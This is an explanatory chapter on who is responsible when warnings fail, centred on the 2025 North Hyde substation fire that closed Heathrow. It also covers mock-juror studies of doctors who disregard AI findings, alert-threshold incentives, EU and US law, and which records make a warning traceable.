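On the night of 20 March 2025, that transformer caught fire. Its protection system disconnected it within about a tenth of a second, and alarms reached two control rooms, so the equipment that reports immediate faults worked. But the fire also damaged a neighbouring transformer, which disconnected 28 minutes later and caused the site's third transformer to disconnect too. The substation lost all its supplies, 71,655 customers lost power, and Heathrow Airport closed for most of the next day.

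### The oil sample at North Hyde

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances Britain's electricity supply and demand, investigated for the government and the energy regulator, Ofgem. NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) traces the fire to a bushing, an insulated connector that carries electricity into the transformer. Moisture most likely entered the bushing and caused a short circuit, which ignited the oil.

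In July 2018, oil samples had shown a moisture level in that bushing in category 1, the highest in National Grid's technical guidance. The category was assigned by applying a fixed limit to the test result, without a statistical model or AI. Under the guidance, such a reading indicated "an imminent fault", and the transformer had to stay out of service until engineers replaced the bushing or took other precautions. The reading was entered in the company's online system, but no one took the required precautions.

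The company then had several chances to notice:

| Date | Opportunity | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | New procedure for oil sampling | It did not require staff to check old records |
| October 2021 | Planned maintenance | National Grid gave priority to riskier work elsewhere |
| October 2022 | Planned maintenance | A problem with a neighbouring transformer prevented it |
| From December 2022 | Surveys for heat and radio interference every three months | They raised no concerns, and could not detect moisture itself |
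| September 2024 | Planned maintenance | A defect at another substation meant that North Hyde had to stay in service |
| May 2025 | Planned maintenance, later moved to November | The fire came first |

The next survey was due on 23 March, three days after the fire began. Most of the postponements had a defensible reason, but whoever approved them apparently did not know about the moisture reading. The transformer's official score for wear was 12.7 out of 100, where 100 means the end of its life. That score left out the bushings because engineers can replace them separately, so it did not alert managers to the problem. The planned maintenance did not include sampling the bushing oil, although NESO considers that staff could have taken a sample then.

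In its response, National Grid called its inspection and maintenance programme "comprehensive" and supported NESO's recommendations. It has begun a full review of its oil sampling and is checking every recorded sample to see whether any follow-up was missed. Its statement gave no reason for the inaction in 2018.

Ofgem opened an investigation on 2 July 2025 and described the cause as a "preventable, technical fault" (Ofgem, 2025). It is examining whether National Grid met its legal duty to maintain an efficient transmission system and its licence duty to have the resources to run it properly. Opening the investigation did not imply guilt. Ofgem's July 2026 annual report lists the investigation with no outcome (Ofgem, 2026).

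Ofgem also asked for an independent audit of equipment at 20 National Grid substations. According to Ofgem's *National Grid Electricity Transmission*, the auditors found good practice overall, and the regulator asked the company to review five areas. This is only mildly reassuring, because if one substation in 20 had a forgotten reading like North Hyde's, a random sample of 20 would include no such substation 36 per cent of the time.

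The investigation could end in a settlement, as a related case did. In March 2026, Ofgem closed an inquiry into poorly maintained equipment at another substation, Harker, after National Grid agreed to pay £20 million. The money goes to a redress scheme that funds charities, so a similar settlement over North Hyde would punish the company without compensating the airport or its passengers.

### Who pays for a closed airport?

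BBC's *Heathrow considering legal action against National Grid over fire* reports that Heathrow said National Grid "could and should" have prevented the fire, and was considering legal action. City AM's *Heathrow* reports that airlines put their costs at £80 million to £100 million.

A negligence claim would face an obstacle in *Spartan Steel* (1973), where contractors cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnaces. The English Court of Appeal awarded the factory the value of the spoiled metal and the profit on it, but not the profit on later batches it could not make. Lost flights look more like the later batches. A contract claim would also be difficult, because Heathrow's connection agreement is with the local distribution company, not National Grid.

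Heathrow's own choices increased the loss. The airport has three supply points, and its managers knew that losing one would stop critical systems for hours. Under their plan, switching to the other two took 10 to 12 hours. NESO reports that the energy companies did not know this, so National Grid may have underestimated the harm a fire at North Hyde could cause.

American courts sometimes judge such decisions with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, p, times the loss, L:

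B < pL

This is close to the cost-loss rule for warnings, except that the cost of the precaution replaces the cost of a false alarm. English courts weigh similar factors without a formula. Suppose that replacing the bushing would have cost £200,000 and its failure would have caused a loss of £80 million. Replacement was then worthwhile if it removed a risk of more than 0.25 per cent. If National Grid knew nothing about Heathrow's weakness and expected a loss of only £5 million, the threshold rises to 4 per cent. The fault was imminent under the company's own guidance, so the risk should exceed either threshold.

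### When somebody ignores a warning

It is unclear whether anyone received the North Hyde reading. A category 1 result in a database helps only if someone looks it up or the software sends it to a person who can take the transformer out of service. NESO blames ineffective controls and does not single out an engineer. That puts the responsibility on the company, which relied on staff to connect a test result with a repair and had no reliable way to check that they did.

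If a named person did receive a warning, judging them fairly depends on what they knew at the time. At Ringford, the standby operator heard about high turbidity by phone and had a plausible, harmless explanation for it. The control centre later received more alarms and had less excuse for ignoring them.

Responsibility also depends on the history of false alarms. At Turret, the managers who had let nuisance alarms continue bear much of the responsibility for staff dismissing the first real one. A true warning can also look false for a long time. In 2023, an engineer would have seen that a transformer at North Hyde had run for five years after a sign of "imminent" failure, and might have concluded that the category was too cautious.

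An employer must also give the recipient enough time and authority. Professional operators in the simulator tests could not keep up with 30 alarms in 10 minutes, so an employer that assigns that many to one person has decided that some will go unanswered. A nurse who is not allowed to change a treatment can be answerable for failing to call a doctor, but not for the doctor's failure to come.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way people blame the nearest human when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside it, but here the operator takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers. Software that logs every dismissed warning can make this worse, because the log records who dismissed a warning but not how many others were on the screen.

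### How mock jurors judge doctors who disregard AI

Experiments in the United States have tested how the public assigns blame in such cases. For *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues had 1,334 adults read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They randomly varied whether the radiologist had used an AI program and what it had found. They then asked participants whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

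| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist missed the brain bleed or cancer in every version. When the radiologist had disregarded a correct AI finding, the share of people siding with the patient rose by 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the AI had also missed the problem, the share fell only slightly, by amounts that chance could explain.

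Participants who were also told how often the AI was wrong were more lenient towards the radiologist. That is reasonable, because if half of a program's positive findings are false, a competent radiologist will reject many of them and occasionally reject a true one. A juror who isn't told the error rate knows about the one warning that proved right, but not about the false ones the radiologist correctly dismissed.

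In an earlier experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*) varied the advice instead. They gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor chose a drug dose and the patient was harmed. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more reasonable if they accepted it. Participants did not similarly favor doctors for rejecting non-standard advice, even though those doctors gave standard care.

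Both experiments used short written stories. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive a judge's instructions and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury, so the percentages are poor forecasts of verdicts. The comparisons between groups are more trustworthy because the participants were assigned at random. Those comparisons give doctors a reason to follow an AI warning even when they think it is wrong.

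### When a warning is wrong

At the illustrative waterworks, the best threshold was 0.5 per cent, so a well-run system could send many false alarms for every correct warning. If a technician drives out and finds clean water, nobody has necessarily made a mistake. Punishing whoever set the threshold for those false alarms would push the next person to raise it, and households would get fewer warnings of real contamination.

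The case is different if the false alarm came from a fault that a test would have found. In the Cincinnati trial, bugs or wrong settings in the detection software caused about a third of all alerts. A utility that leaves such an error in place is answerable for the wasted call-outs, and so is a supplier that knew about it. A hospital is likewise answerable for false alarms if it copies another hospital's warning threshold without first testing it on its own patients with the alerts hidden from staff.

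A single false alarm rarely shows which explanation is right, but a count of them can. Suppose a supplier promises an average of 36 false alarms a year, and the waterworks receives 50. If false alarms arrive independently, a count that high would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. Either the supplier's figure was wrong or something has changed since. Repeated alarms from one broken sensor are not independent, so an engineer should group related alarms before counting.

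A warning can also identify a real danger but prompt the wrong response. In the Nevada case, the sepsis alert led to an order for fluids that could have harmed the patient. Detecting sepsis more accurately would not remove that risk. The hospital is responsible for the procedure that links the alert to treatment, including any exceptions, and for letting the nurse object.

### When no warning comes

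Available instruments cannot detect some dangers. In Cincinnati, they could not detect one toxic chemical until its concentration was far above a harmful level. If a poisoning goes undetected for that reason, the software's developer has done nothing wrong, provided the utility knew about this limitation. A supplier that advertised protection against every contaminant would have a much weaker defence.

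Other warnings are never sent because of a decision about money. A utility that counts only its own losses may set the warning threshold at a 4.8 per cent risk of contamination, when 0.5 per cent would serve the public better. If the software puts the risk at 2 per cent, sends no warning, and contamination follows, the managers who chose the threshold should answer for the missing warning, because the detector worked. An investigator can tell these cases apart only if the software recorded scores below the threshold as well as the warnings it sent.

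North Hyde falls between the two. Continuous monitoring might have detected electrical discharge in the bushing before the fire. Ofgem had allowed National Grid £18.65 million, plus indirect costs, for advanced monitoring, and the company chose sites by criteria such as the age and past performance of their equipment. North Hyde did not qualify. No company can monitor everything, and choosing sites by risk is sensible, so the lack of monitoring alone is weak evidence of negligence. But a category 1 reading should raise a site's priority for monitoring.

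### How fear of liability distorts warnings

A supplier often pays more for silence than for noise. If its software misses a disaster, it may face a lawsuit, while its customer pays for most of the false alarms. Return to the waterworks, where a false call-out costs €2,000 and a timely response avoids a loss of €400,000. Suppose that the supplier expects to bear 10 per cent of the loss from a missed event but only 1 per cent of the cost of a false alarm. Its own best threshold is

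20 / (20 + 40,000) = 0.05 per cent

That is a tenth of the right threshold. The supplier would send warnings at probabilities where responding costs far more than it saves.

Prescribing software is under the same pressure. *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* (Greenberg and Ridgely, 2011) discusses how fear of lawsuits discourages suppliers and hospitals from removing trivial drug-interaction alerts. They can be blamed if a patient comes to harm after they remove an alert, but nobody sues over an alert that tired a doctor out. The extra alerts also shift legal risk to the doctor, because the supplier can argue that it did its part by warning, and the mock-juror results suggest that a doctor who dismissed the warning will look worse.

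One answer is for experts to agree on a list of which warnings to send, and for the law to protect those who follow it. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2012) convened a panel that chose 15 drug interactions serious enough to justify an alert in every system. A companion study identified 33 common interactions whose alerts need not interrupt anyone. Such lists work better for drug interactions, which are much the same everywhere, than for water quality, which varies between stations.

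Contracts could correct the supplier's incentive more directly. If the supplier in the example paid 10 per cent of the cost of both false alarms and missed events, its best threshold would be 200 / 40,200, or about 0.5 per cent, which is also the best threshold for all parties combined. The supplier's share can be small, as long as it is the same for both kinds of error.

Organisations are tempted to avoid recording warnings, because a record that could help prevent an accident can also prove afterwards that the company knew of the danger. National Grid's 2018 reading is the central evidence against it, and a company that had never sampled the oil would not have had that reading to explain. Staff who understand this may make a phone call instead of a log entry, or describe a danger vaguely.

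Such suspicions are hard to settle. In July 2026 a member of parliament reported whistleblowers' concerns about record keeping at NESO itself. A law firm interviewed 36 witnesses and found no evidence that managers had told staff to delete, alter or suppress records during that June's heatwave, according to EconoTimes' *Britain’s Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records* (2026). The firm recommended changes to how employees raise concerns, and Ofgem is still examining whether worry about NESO's reputation affected decisions.

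Lawmakers can protect people who report problems, and they can penalise organisations that keep no records. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it. In medicine, a 2005 federal law keeps reports to certified patient safety organisations largely out of malpractice cases. ECRI, a non-profit group that studies the safety of medical technology, runs one of these organisations, and in 2026 it extended its reporting network to errors involving AI.

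A shared network can reveal faults that no single hospital would recognise. If a flaw causes one serious failure in every 50 years of use at a hospital, most hospitals will never see it, but 100 hospitals that pool their reports will see about two a year. The reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many failures go unreported or how often the software was right. Confidentiality may also prevent an injured patient from using the report.

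### The law in December 2026

No single law covers every warning system. The main new rules in the European Union and the United States apply to different products and take effect at different times:

| Rule | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
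| EU AI Act, medical devices | AI in devices that need an outside assessment | Duties apply from 2 August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm from defective products, including software | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| US guidance on clinical decision support | Which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device | Revised in January 2026 |

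In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. Once the duties apply, developers will have to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. The systems will also have to record events automatically. Organisations that use them will have to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority".

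Developers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A blackout like North Hyde's might not meet that description, because nearly all customers had power again by the next afternoon. Most incidents involving medical devices are reported under existing device law instead.

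The Act would also miss most of the substation and water works failures described so far. It does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so a fixed turbidity limit falls outside it. A utility that replaced that limit with a statistical model could take on legal duties, even if the model were safer. North Hyde and Pembury are outside the EU in any case.

The Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for injury, and for some damage to property, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, so having no records, usually an advantage, can count against it. A patient harmed because an alarm was defective could claim under the directive. Heathrow could not have, even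 if it were in the EU, because only individuals can claim. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so claims based on carelessness still depend on national law.

In 2016 the US Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. The FDA's non-binding guidance explains how the agency applies this test, and the 2026 revision is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation. Software that warns of emergencies is generally still regulated as a medical device, because a clinician with minutes to act has no time to check the reasoning. For regulated devices, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, usually within 30 days, and hospitals must report deaths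 within 10 working days.

FDA regulation does not determine who pays when something goes wrong. A patient can still sue the doctor or hospital under state law, and the supplier's contract may require the hospital to cover the supplier's losses.

### Records that let an investigator reconstruct a warning

An investigator needs to follow a warning from the first reading to the last action, including the points where it stopped. The incidents in all three sectors suggest what to keep:

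| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Raw readings, with the time of each and the sensor's condition | Whether the danger was detectable |
| Scores below the threshold, and warnings that a filter hid | Whether the software missed the danger or someone chose not to hear about it |
| The version of the software and the threshold in force | Whether the system behaved as designed |
| Every change to a setting, with a name and a reason | Who disabled an alarm, as at O'Brien's Bridge |
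| The exact message, its recipients and delivery receipts | Whether it arrived, as it did not at Phantasialand |
| Acknowledgements, decisions and reasons | What the recipient believed at the time |
| Other warnings on the screen, and the past share of false ones | Whether a reasonable person could have responded |
| The completed repair, linked to the original warning | Whether anyone removed the danger |

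The last link was missing at North Hyde. Ordinary software could have searched the database each night for category 1 readings with no completed repair and sent the list to a manager. It could have found the North Hyde reading on any of more than 2,400 nights.

The utility should keep additional records for a language-model agent, because an investigator cannot rely on running the model again. The same model can give different answers to the same question, and its developer may later withdraw it. The records should include the agent's instructions, the documents and readings it received, each action it took in other programs, and the message it sent. An explanation the agent writes afterwards is a poor substitute, because it may not describe what produced the decision.

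Records also have to last long enough. The AI Act requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. If National Grid had deleted the July 2018 reading after six months, the reading would have been gone by early 2019, six years before the fire. For slow faults, a sensible retention period is the working life of the equipment plus the time allowed for legal claims. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces only about 2.1 million readings in 20 years, which are cheap to store. Hospital records are more sensitive, so a hospital should restrict access to them and record who opens them.
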